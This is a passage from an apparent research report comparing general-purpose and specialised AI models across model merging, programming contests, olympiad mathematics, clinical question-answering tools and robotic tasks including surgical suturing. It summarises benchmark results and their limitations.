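### When averaging does most of the work

Simple averaging worked far better in another experiment from November 2026. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined five specialists trained from the same 30-billion-parameter model for text and images. The specialists covered science and mathematics, general questions about images, documents, finding items on a screen, and questions about physical space that a robot might face.

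The original model averaged 58.1. Merging the specialists with equal weights raised this to 67.6 without further training, and a short distillation then raised it to 69.8. A model that matched the best specialist in every field would have scored 70.9. Merging alone closed 74% of the gap between the original model and that score, and the two stages together closed 92%.

One reason may be that two of the specialists were already good at almost everything. Before specialising in documents or screens, each had learned from examples in several fields. The document specialist alone averaged 68.4, higher than the merged model before distillation. But merging didn't depend entirely on these broad specialists. In a second test with four narrow ones, the merged model was still a better starting point for distillation than the best single specialist.

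The final model beat the specialist in physical space by 57.1 to 56.0. The document specialist had also beaten that specialist on one test of spatial relations, and the combined model kept some of this advantage, which helps explain the result. In the other four fields, the combined model remained 1.4 to 1.9 points behind the specialists. Chang and colleagues found that repeating an evaluation could change a field's score by up to 0.7 points, so these gaps are probably real. Training for four times as many steps didn't close them, and the average was still no higher than 69.8.

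Public results from a much larger model, MiMo-V2-Flash, are at least as good. Ma and colleagues used distillation to combine specialists into this 309-billion-parameter model. It beat the relevant specialist on five of seven tests, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and lost on the other two, by 0.8 and 2.2 points.

### Which specialists can be combined?

All these specialists are fine-tuned copies of a general model, which are the easiest kind of specialist for a general model to match. In each of the main experiments, they also have the same architecture and size as the student. Averaging the networks' weights requires this, because each weight in one network needs a counterpart in the others. Comparing probabilities token by token requires at least a shared vocabulary. Liang and colleagues leave teachers that are larger than the student, or have a different architecture, to future work.

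The six specialists had also gained only 3.57 points on average over the student. The training all six shared had already raised the original Qwen model's average by 8.63 points. If most of what a specialist needs is already in the shared model, a single network has relatively little left to store. The company scored four of the six skills, including perception, only on its private tests, so outsiders can't check how demanding those tests were.

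The experiment with public data is stronger evidence on this point, because its specialists had gained 27 points on average. On a test of tool use, the student scored 5.3, the specialist 66.7 and the combined model 69.3. But the combined model recovered only about 70% of the specialist's gain on medical exam questions, where the student scored 69.5, the specialist 80.7 and the combined model 77.3.

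Specialists can teach a model with a different architecture if they write out training examples, as DeepSeek-V3.2's specialists did. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, trained specialists in subjects such as chemistry and physics, then used the specialists' written reasoning to train student models, some from other model families. Specialists that had changed more from their original model tended to be more precise in their own field but to have lost more general ability, and their students tended to show the same strengths and weaknesses.

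A protein or weather network would be much harder to combine with a language model. The weather network GraphCast outputs a state of the atmosphere rather than probabilities for the next word, and its weights have no counterparts in a language model. It could still generate examples for a general model to learn from, but none of these teams tried this.

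## Do general language models beat specialised ones at programming, mathematics and medicine?

Training and combining specialists is worthwhile only if they do better than general models. In programming, mathematics and medicine, most specialised systems are language models that developers have trained further or built extra software around. The next general model to be released is often harder for these systems to beat than the one they were built on.

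### A programming specialist and its successor

The International Olympiad in Informatics is a programming contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each. The points come from subtasks, such as a version of the problem with only small inputs. A contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keeps the best score on each subtask.

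In 2024 OpenAI entered a specialist called o1-ioi. The company's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how it made this system from o1, a general model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason step by step. OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then added a hand-built procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
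2. It also wrote test inputs, and the procedure grouped together programs that gave the same output on every input.
3. The procedure ranked the groups, using a learned estimate of each program's quality and penalties for failed tests.
4. It submitted the top-ranked programs, starting with the hardest subtasks, up to the limit of 50 per problem.

o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the middle of the human field. Fifty random choices would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure was worth 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362.14, just above the threshold for a gold medal. Good enough programs were among the candidates, but the procedure often failed to pick them out.

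OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, the general model that followed o1, this time without splitting them into subtasks. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing power to produce. o3 scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold. It had learned to do some of the checking itself, often by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of its faster solution.

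This doesn't prove that the hand-built procedure was useless, because o3 also had much more training than o1. The version that took the olympiad test had more recent training data too, although that data ended before the contest. Measuring the procedure's effect would require running o3 both with and without it, and OpenAI reports only the result without it.

The comparison between o1 and o1-ioi is cleaner, since o1-ioi was built from o1. OpenAI estimated its models' ratings on Codeforces, a contest website that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players. o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised this to 1807, rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. On this scale, a player 500 points ahead should win about 95% of the time. The 541 points gained from specialisation therefore made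 o1 a far stronger competitor, but o3, the next general model, reached 2724 without the selection procedure, 1,051 points above o1.

### Tuning a small model and a large one

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tested how much tuning helps models of different sizes. They started with two of NVIDIA's general models, Nano (3 billion active parameters) and Ultra (55 billion). They collected 22,000 contest problems and had another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write worked solutions. They then fine-tuned Nano on 1.2 million of these solutions and Ultra on about 478,000. Nano also had a further stage of reinforcement learning, which the team lacked the resources to repeat for Ultra.

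The table gives each model's average percentage of points earned or problems solved, with one attempt per problem. The three tests are the 2025 olympiad, the 2025 world finals of the ICPC (a university contest), and LiveCodeBench Pro (a collection of difficult contest problems).

| Model | Olympiad 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, untuned | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano, tuned | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
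| Ultra, untuned | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra, tuned | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.8 | 69.6 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (the teacher) | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |

The tuned Nano beat the untuned Ultra on the olympiad and came close on the other two tests, although it uses about one-eighteenth as many weights per token. That is a strong argument for a specialised model when a programming system needs to be cheap or fast. However, both of NVIDIA's tuned models did worse on the olympiad than three general models that nobody had tuned for contests, including the one used to train them.

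Tuning raised Nano's olympiad score by 26.8 percentage points and Ultra's by 5.2. Part of the difference may come from Ultra's shorter training. Ultra also had less to learn from this teacher, because it started 9.8 points behind the teacher, while Nano started 33.6 points behind.

A scaffold called GenCorrect raised Ultra's score much more than tuning did. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the scaffold submits ten that differ as much as possible. The scaffold then shows the model three earlier programs and the best scores so far on each subtask before it writes the next batch. This raised the tuned Ultra's score by 198 points, from 304 to 502 out of 600, while tuning had added 31. Nano rose from 291 to 468, so both models passed the gold threshold of 438.3.

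Ficek and colleagues then built a system for the 2026 olympiad. They tuned Ultra on solutions from GLM-5.2, which had the best single-attempt score on the 2025 problems, and this raised Ultra's score on those problems to 59.4%. They also stored the weights in about four bits each, which made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score by 6.6 percentage points. The extra speed let it write 1,000 programs per problem in the last round. To help choose ten of them, the team used a version of o1-ioi's method, which runs programs on generated inputs.

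The system took part in the contest unofficially, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. It scored 535.4, and the best human scored 498.27. The more general version of GenCorrect averaged 521.7 over five later runs, so the changes made for this contest may have contributed little. One of those five runs scored 495.0, slightly below the best human's score.

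The result was also expensive. The system could write up to 1,800 programs for each of the six problems. If each program took about 84,000 tokens, the average on the 2025 problems, the maximum would be roughly 900 million tokens, or about $9,000 at $10 per million. The team used up to 760 graphics processors at once.

Ficek and colleagues' specialised system beat the best human contestant, but they report no general model's score on the 2026 problems, so their result doesn't show that a specialist can beat the best general model. A fair comparison would have to give the general model the same number of attempts and the same feedback, since these raised Ultra's score far more than tuning did. GLM-5.2 would be an obvious candidate, because it still scored 6.6 points higher on the 2025 problems than the Ultra model that had learned from it.

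### From olympiad geometry to an open problem

In mathematics, the leading systems of 2024 were specialised. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combined a language model that suggested extra points and lines for a diagram with a program that deduced what followed from them. AlphaProof used reinforcement learning to search for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In July 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

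A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit, and neither company needed a separate system for geometry. The scores aren't directly comparable with the previous year's because the problems were different. Google had also given its model extra training on theorem-proving.

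In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had gone beyond contest problems and disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

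A finer grid does better. Suppose that the grid's spacing is one-fifth. Each point away from the edge then has neighbours at distance 1 that are five steps along a row or column, and others that are three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 neighbours, or about 6n pairs. With the best choice of spacing for each n, this method gives

n^(1 + C / ln ln n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

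OpenAI's model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1, where δ is a fixed number above zero. This disproves the conjecture because δ doesn't shrink as n grows. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grids come from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that produce many more differences of length 1. It used ideas from algebraic number theory that experts in that field knew well but hadn't expected to matter for points in a plane.

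OpenAI said it hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics, built a scaffold to search through proof strategies or aimed the model at this problem in particular. All three are worth checking for any AI proof. For example, if a general model finds a proof only when a purpose-built program coordinates hundreds of copies of it, the whole system is specialised even though the model's weights are general.

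OpenAI didn't publish its model's training data, and a model can still count as general-purpose after a great deal of training on mathematics. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and didn't say how many it failed to solve, so one famous success gives little idea of its reliability. No specialised system tried the problem under the same conditions.

The proof does suggest one advantage of breadth, because it depended on having the relevant ideas from both fields available in one system. A system restricted to the language of school geometry, as AlphaGeometry was, couldn't have stated the argument. AlphaProof's language was broad enough to state it, so its specialisation in formal proofs wouldn't have ruled out this solution in principle.

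### Two medical studies with opposite results

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are commercial tools that answer doctors' clinical questions. Both are built on language models, but their makers don't publish the designs. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the tools' specialisation comes from extra medical training and how much from software that finds and cites medical literature. Two studies from 2026 compared OpenEvidence with leading general models and reached opposite conclusions.

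The 2025 preprint of the first study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested both clinical tools on 1,000 questions and found that they scored lower than GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead and added a test with human graders. The general models outperformed the clinical tools on all three tests.

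EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

The third test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to its private version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), the average scores were 3.62 for Gemini, 3.54 for GPT and 3.52 for Claude, against 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. But OpenEvidence did worst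 on clarity, with 2.84, and the team concluded that its problem was communication rather than knowledge. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A group of 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons between pairs of answers, again without knowing which system had written which. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty and could call the two answers equal. The team measured success by

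win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons.

On accuracy, for example, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 points for OpenEvidence. The rest were ties.

The main analysis used only the physicians who saw answers without citations, about two-thirds of the group. OpenEvidence had an average win difference of 24.7 points on accuracy over its three rivals. A physician could find both answers acceptable and one slightly more accurate, so this doesn't mean that 24.7% more of its answers were correct. If only a "much better" rating counts as a win, the figure falls to 9.6 points. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on the quality of its sources, at 38.8 points.

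| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | Users of a hospital's private GPT | Users of OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Task for the physicians | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose between two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Through its website | Through a direct software connection |
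| OpenEvidence's role | None; it demanded a retraction | Supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians |
| Ahead on the real questions | The general models | OpenEvidence |

### Why the medical results differ

In both studies, the winner was the kind of system the doctors had been using when they wrote the questions. Doctors may choose different tools for different purposes. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, quotes Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education. Rodman uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as drug doses, but takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion. If many doctors do the same, a sample of questions from either OpenEvidence or a general chatbot will contain more of the kind that system handles well.

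This can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench and got opposite results. OpenEvidence was more than 14 percentage points behind every general model in the first study, but in the second it had a win difference of 14.1 points on accuracy and led on everything else the physicians judged.

One difference is that AI models graded the HealthBench answers in the first study, checking each against criteria written in advance. OpenAI had created the benchmark, and at first the only grader was its own GPT-4.1. After the peer reviewers objected, the team replaced it with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models being compared with the clinical tools. One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* still thought the physicians' scores should be the main evidence.

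Feng and colleagues also tested AI judges and found reasons to distrust them. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and a panel of three models ranked the systems in an order that barely matched the physicians' order. But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so AI grading alone probably didn't reverse the result.

The lists of criteria may have mattered more. A reviewer of the first study pointed out that OpenEvidence writes for health professionals, whereas HealthBench also contains conversations with patients. An answer that a cardiologist likes for its brevity could lose points for not explaining a term. Physicians who compare two answers themselves can judge by what they would want to read.

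Timing and access may also have affected the results. Vishwanath and colleagues collected some of OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and others in February 2026, while all the general models' answers in the final version of their paper came from February 2026. They had no direct connection to OpenEvidence, so they used its website, where hidden instructions or length limits could have affected the answers. Feng and colleagues tested the June 2026 version through a direct connection, and OpenEvidence could have improved a great deal by then.

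The second study also has weaknesses. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. Slightly more than half of the respondents were registered OpenEvidence users, and they liked its answers more than the others did. But its win difference on accuracy was still 22.6 points among physicians without an account. It was 17.2 points when OpenEvidence's answer was the shorter of the two, so length doesn't explain the lead.

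Feng and colleagues don't work for OpenEvidence, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. That makes bias in the analysis unlikely, but an unusual choice of questions or physicians could still have skewed the results. The team also gave the general models little guidance on how to answer a doctor, so better instructions might reduce OpenEvidence's lead.

OpenEvidence accused the first team of a conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company said the team had asked to use its software in a competing product and published the paper after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and that it stood by the results. UpToDate objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the sample of real questions because the team had published only examples. Feng and colleagues released all of their questions.

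The physicians' ratings deserve more weight than the exam scores in both studies. They suggest that specialisation can make answers more useful to doctors who ask the kind of question that OpenEvidence receives, especially if they care about sources, but that it didn't help on questions from a hospital's general chatbot. Neither study measured whether patients did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

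### Tests with more models

Comparisons between two or three products depend heavily on which products the researchers choose, so tests with dozens of models are a useful check. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases that doctors had answered in online medical communities. GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%, while the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%.

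Yan and colleagues conclude that general models consistently beat medical ones, probably because they are larger and have more varied training, but the scores support a weaker conclusion. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, only Grok 4.1 did better than the medical model Baichuan M3, which was well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%). Specialisation also seemed to help small models. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model. The grader was again GPT-4.1, whose scores correlated only moderately with physicians' scores (0.54).

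General models also scored higher on *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE) (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. Many of the questions require reading a graph or a microscope image. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science models 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model 29.0%.

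All four science models belong to the Chinese Intern family, so the comparison is closer to a test of one developer than of specialisation. One of them, Intern-S1-Pro, was the generalist in the earlier comparison with a biology specialist. Han and colleagues also warn that they didn't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size and training.

Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa (2026), in *Generalist vs. Specialist Vision Models for Building Attributes*, compared ten general models with four specialists that had a narrower purpose. The specialists had learned to recognise features such as wall material, roof shape or number of floors from photographs. The test covered buildings in Europe, the United States and the Philippines. In 22 comparisons with the best general model for the task, the specialists were clearly behind in 15 and roughly level in the other seven.

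Picking the best of ten general models for each comparison favours the general models, because one may do well by luck. But a single general model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had the highest or equal highest score in 10 of 15 test conditions, and no other model clearly beat it in any of the 15. The specialists' main weakness was unfamiliar material. A network that identifies roof materials scored 48.2% on one set of cities but only 15.3% in Florida, where always answering "asphalt shingle" would have scored higher. The specialist for wall materials did about as well as the best general models on Street View photographs from London and Scotland, but did clearly worse than they did on photographs from another source, even though some of those photographs came from cities it had trained on.

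A model can also specialise in a form of answer instead of a subject. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, chooses between given options and doesn't write text. In *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared it with 19 language models on 13 multiple-choice tests. Jev had the best score on a corrected version of a broad academic test (95.0%) and on a set of school science questions (97.6%). On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, it scored 75.0%, below all 19 language models. Even Mistral-7B, a small model that was at least 13 points behind Jev on every other test, scored 76.7%.

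This is probably because a language model can write out a calculation before choosing an answer, while Jev has to choose immediately. Jev's lead in school science is less informative, because it was only 0.1 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 97.5%, and Li and colleagues tested each of these models once. Some of the general models' scores also look too low. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 70.2% on a common-sense test where the much older GPT-4o had scored 87.1%, which suggests a problem with the instructions or the format.

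### When specialisation still pays

In these results, narrow training usually improves a model, but a large, recent general model often beats a specialist built from a smaller or older one. OpenEvidence's success with its own users' questions is the main exception. The results don't prove that breadth itself helps, because the winning general models also had more parameters, more training or both.

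Recent training data matters in medicine partly because the facts change. In Yan and colleagues' tests, 32 of the 38 models did worse on cases from after their training data ended than on the whole set. Some of that drop may come from models having seen the older cases during training. If developers rarely update a specialised model, it will fall behind general models for both reasons.

Specialised help also tends to add less when the model is already strong. The table compares three kinds of help: tuning on contest problems, a search of medical literature for cases from January 2026, and tools for the SEE science questions.

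| Kind of help | Weaker model | Without help | With help | Stronger model | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest tuning | Nano | 21.7 | 48.5 | Ultra | 45.5 | 50.7 |
| Medical search | Qwen3-14B | 8.7 | 15.5 | GPT-5.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Science tools | Qwen3.8 Flash | 36.6 | 45.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 56.1 |

The pairs aren't perfectly matched. Ultra had less tuning than Nano, and Gemini could search the web but not run code, while Qwen3.8 Flash could do both. But in every row, the weaker model gained at least five times as much as the stronger one. A strong general model has probably already learned much of what a narrow data set or a search would supply.

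GenCorrect had the opposite effect, adding 177 points to the tuned Nano's olympiad score and 198 to the tuned Ultra's, although Ultra had started slightly ahead. This scaffold gives the model more attempts and feedback on which ones worked, rather than knowledge it lacks, and the larger model made better use of that feedback. Specialisation of this kind may therefore remain valuable as general models improve, while a specialised system whose main advantage is extra knowledge has to be rebuilt on newer base models to stay ahead.

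## Can one robot model match specialists at physical tasks, including surgery?

The olympiad systems could write hundreds of programs for one problem and submit the best, but a robot can't undo dropping a cup or cutting the wrong vessel. Robot models also have much less training data, because the web holds vast amounts of text but very few recordings of how a robot's joints should move. Robots therefore test whether general models can catch up with specialists when training data are scarce.

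### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Ai and colleagues at the American start-up Physical Intelligence built one such model, π0.7, and presented it in April 2026. It combines a large vision-language network with a small action network. The large network started out as Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on text and images, so π0.7 doesn't need robot data to learn what a spoon looks like. The small network refines a block of 50 movements in five passes. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new block based on more recent images.

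Robot recordings vary widely in quality, since some human operators are clumsy and earlier models often failed. A network that imitated all the recordings equally would learn a mixture of good and bad technique. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When π0.7 is running, its prompt specifies the task along with quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached.

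The developers can also exaggerate the effect of these labels. The action network then calculates each refinement of the movements twice, with and without the labels, and uses

refinement = with labels + β × (with labels − without labels),

where β is between 1.3 and 2.2. Suppose a refinement would turn a joint by 1 degree with the labels and by 0.8 degrees without them. If β is 1.3, the joint turns by 1.26 degrees.

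To test the labels, the team sorted its laundry recordings by speed and quality, then trained one model with labels and one without on each of four sets: the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all the recordings. The models with labels kept improving as the team added worse recordings, but the extra recordings could make a model without labels worse. Labelling therefore lets developers use data they would otherwise have to throw away, which is valuable when every hour of data requires a real robot.

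### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Physical Intelligence already had specialists to compare π0.7 with. Its paper *π*0.6* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned an earlier general model, π0.6, separately for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Training a robot to copy human demonstrations can easily get it to succeed half the time, but rarely every time. A slightly misplaced gripper can put the robot in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake.

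The company therefore let each specialist practise on real robots. An expert took over when the robot went wrong, and these corrections became new training examples. A separate network estimated how many steps remained in the task, and training treated a movement as good if it reduced this estimate by more than expected. A bad grip on the espresso machine's filter holder could then count against the robot immediately, even if the failure came much later. Practice more than doubled the espresso specialist's success rate and its output per hour. The specialists reached success rates above 90%, and one made espresso from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm.

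Ai and colleagues tested the single π0.7 model on four tasks: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making a double espresso and building a box. It succeeded about as often as the specialists on all four, and it folded more button-up shirts and built more boxes per hour. The team presents these results as charts and doesn't state the number of trials, so readers can't tell whether the small differences are due to luck.

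Physical Intelligence ran the comparison itself, using its own robots and its own specialists. Those specialists were built from an older general model, so the result resembles the one in programming, where o3 overtook a specialist built from its predecessor. A specialist built from π0.7 might still outperform π0.7.

The general model also learned partly from the specialists, because its training data included recordings of their practice. This is a form of distillation, like the methods that combine several language specialists in one network. When the team left out all recordings of robots working on their own, π0.7 did worse on all four tests, especially in speed. So one set of weights can hold the skills of several specialists, but these results don't show that a developer could have skipped the specialists' practice.

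This also doesn't settle whether one AI should both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry, which Goldfeder and colleagues doubt. Making coffee and folding shirts have far more in common than those two tasks do, because both involve guiding grippers by camera.

### What breadth adds

A general robot model can also attempt tasks for which nobody has built a specialist. Ai and colleagues had no recordings of a pair of heavy industrial arms folding laundry, but π0.7 used the arms to fold T-shirts successfully in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had folded shirts with a smaller robot but never with these arms, succeeded about 81% of the time. Operators of the smaller robot had often tilted the gripper, but the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms.

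Some of this flexibility seems to come from varied training data. The team trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse than the second on short tasks that were new to the robot, such as scooping rice into a cooker.

But π0.7 is less reliable on new tasks, typically succeeding 60% to 80% of the time, against more than 90% on many familiar ones. It is also hard to be sure that a task is new. π0.7 couldn't finish loading a sweet potato into an air fryer until a person talked it through the steps, and its developers found only a few related recordings in the training data. In one of them, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a robot arm opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task.

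### A specialist for gallbladder surgery

A 60% success rate is much less acceptable in surgery. The best-known recent result there comes from a specialist system. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it carried out one stage of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead animals. A high-level network plans in words, giving either the next task or a correction, and a low-level network turns these instructions into movements. The corrections are meant to stop small errors from growing into large ones, as they do when a robot only imitates demonstrations.

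According to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*, the system learned from only 17 hours of captioned video, all of it showing researchers removing gallbladders from animal cadavers. Kim and colleagues then tested it on eight gallbladders it had not encountered before, and it succeeded on all eight without human help. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* adds that the system coped when the team moved its starting position or used blood-like dyes to change the look of the tissue.

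Eight successes out of eight are impressive, but they are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that fails once in every 12 operations would have about an even chance of completing eight in a row, and one with a 69% success rate would do so about 5% of the time. Electronics360 reports that the system was slower than a human surgeon, though its results were comparable. Axel Krieger, who led the work at Johns Hopkins University, called it a proof of concept.

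### General and surgical models on the same suture

Suturing allows a more direct comparison. In earlier tests, the general robot models OpenVLA, π0 and an early version of NVIDIA's GR00T all did worse than ACT, a much simpler network trained only on suturing demonstrations.

Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Open-H-Embodiment* that the general models lacked surgical data. Such data are hard to get because hospitals have to protect patients' privacy and researchers can't record the movements of many commercial robots. The largest earlier public collection from a single surgical robot had about 20 hours. The team worked with more than 50 institutions to assemble Open-H, which has 780 hours of video with matching robot movements, from 20 kinds of robot. About 64% of it comes from operations on patients.

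The team then trained NVIDIA's general robot model GR00T-N1.6 further on 601 hours of this material to produce GR00T-H. GR00T-H is more specialised than π0.7 but more general than SRT-H, since its training covered many operations and robots. Neither GR00T model could suture without further training, so the team fine-tuned both on about six hours of suturing demonstrations. It trained ACT on the same demonstrations and also tested LingBot-VA, which predicts video and movements together.

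Each model made 20 attempts to pick up a needle, hand it from one instrument to the other, pass it through a silicone pad, pull it out and tie a knot.

| Model | Training before the suturing demonstrations | Got the needle through the pad | Finished the suture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | General robot data, then 601 hours of surgical data | 12 | 5 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | General robot data | 4 | 0 |
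| LingBot-VA | General video, then 50 hours of surgical data | 1 | 0 |
| ACT | None | 4 | 0 |

GR00T-H was the only model to finish a suture, but 20 attempts is a small sample. If two equally good models had five successes between them, all five would go to the same model about 5% of the time. GR00T-H's larger lead at the needle stage makes luck a less likely explanation. ACT did worse than in its original tests, and the setting may have hurt it more than the other models, because the instruments had worn and the team had replaced some cameras. Equipment also changes in real operating theatres, so GR00T-H's resistance to such changes is an advantage.

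Tests of individual steps show how general and surgical training contribute:

| Average success on individual steps | ACT | GR00T-N1.6 | GR00T-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 hours of demonstrations | 47% | 20% | 47% |
| About 6 hours of demonstrations | 50% | 37% | 73% |
| Unfamiliar wound and lighting | 5% | 30% | 54% |

With familiar equipment, GR00T-N1.6, which had general training alone, did worse than ACT, which had none, with both amounts of data. When the wound and the lighting changed, GR00T-N1.6 did much better than ACT. Broad training seems to have made it more adaptable without making it precise. Adding surgical data improved both adaptability and precision.

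### Is the problem the data or the design?

Comparing the two GR00T models gives the best evidence that data matter, because they share an architecture and differ only in their surgical training. With the full set of demonstrations, that training raised the average from 37% to 73%. A lack of surgical data therefore explains much of GR00T-N1.6's weakness.

*Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to support the same conclusion. It tested models on four exercises with a simulated da Vinci surgical robot. π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, succeeded in 22.3% of its attempts on average, and a model that had learned from surgical video succeeded in 77.8%. The second model, a world-action model, predicts future camera images and the robot's movements together. It can therefore learn from ordinary video how a surgical scene changes, without any record of the robot's movements.

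The team also trained the world-action model without surgical video. Every method used the same 10,000 simulated demonstrations, and the team tested each one on 100 attempts per exercise.

| Method | Pick up a needle | Move a peg | Regrasp a needle | Move a peg with two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 36% | 12% | 33% |
| World-action model, no surgical video | 96% | 66% | 50% | 42% |
| World-action model, with surgical video | 99% | 86% | 62% | 64% |
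| DEX | 98% | 77% | 56% | not tested |
| ALOHA | 95% | 14% | 11% | not tested |

Even without surgical video, the world-action model averaged 63.5%, about 41 points above π0.5. Adding the video therefore accounts for only 14 points of the full model's 55-point lead, and even that may overstate the benefit. In a test of training length, whose scores match those for moving a peg, the model without surgical video improved from 66% to 79% when it trained for twice as long. The model with surgical video peaked at 86% and then got worse. Surgical video mainly made learning faster, since the longer training cut the other model's gap to that peak from 20 points to 7.

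A shortage of demonstrations can't fully explain π0.5's failure either. ALOHA, an imitation method without π0.5's broad training, learned from the same examples to pick up a needle 95% of the time. A large model may need more examples to adapt to an unfamiliar robot, or π0.5 may have needed different training settings. DEX, a method designed for surgical exercises in this simulator, also beat the world-action model without surgical video on all three exercises both attempted.

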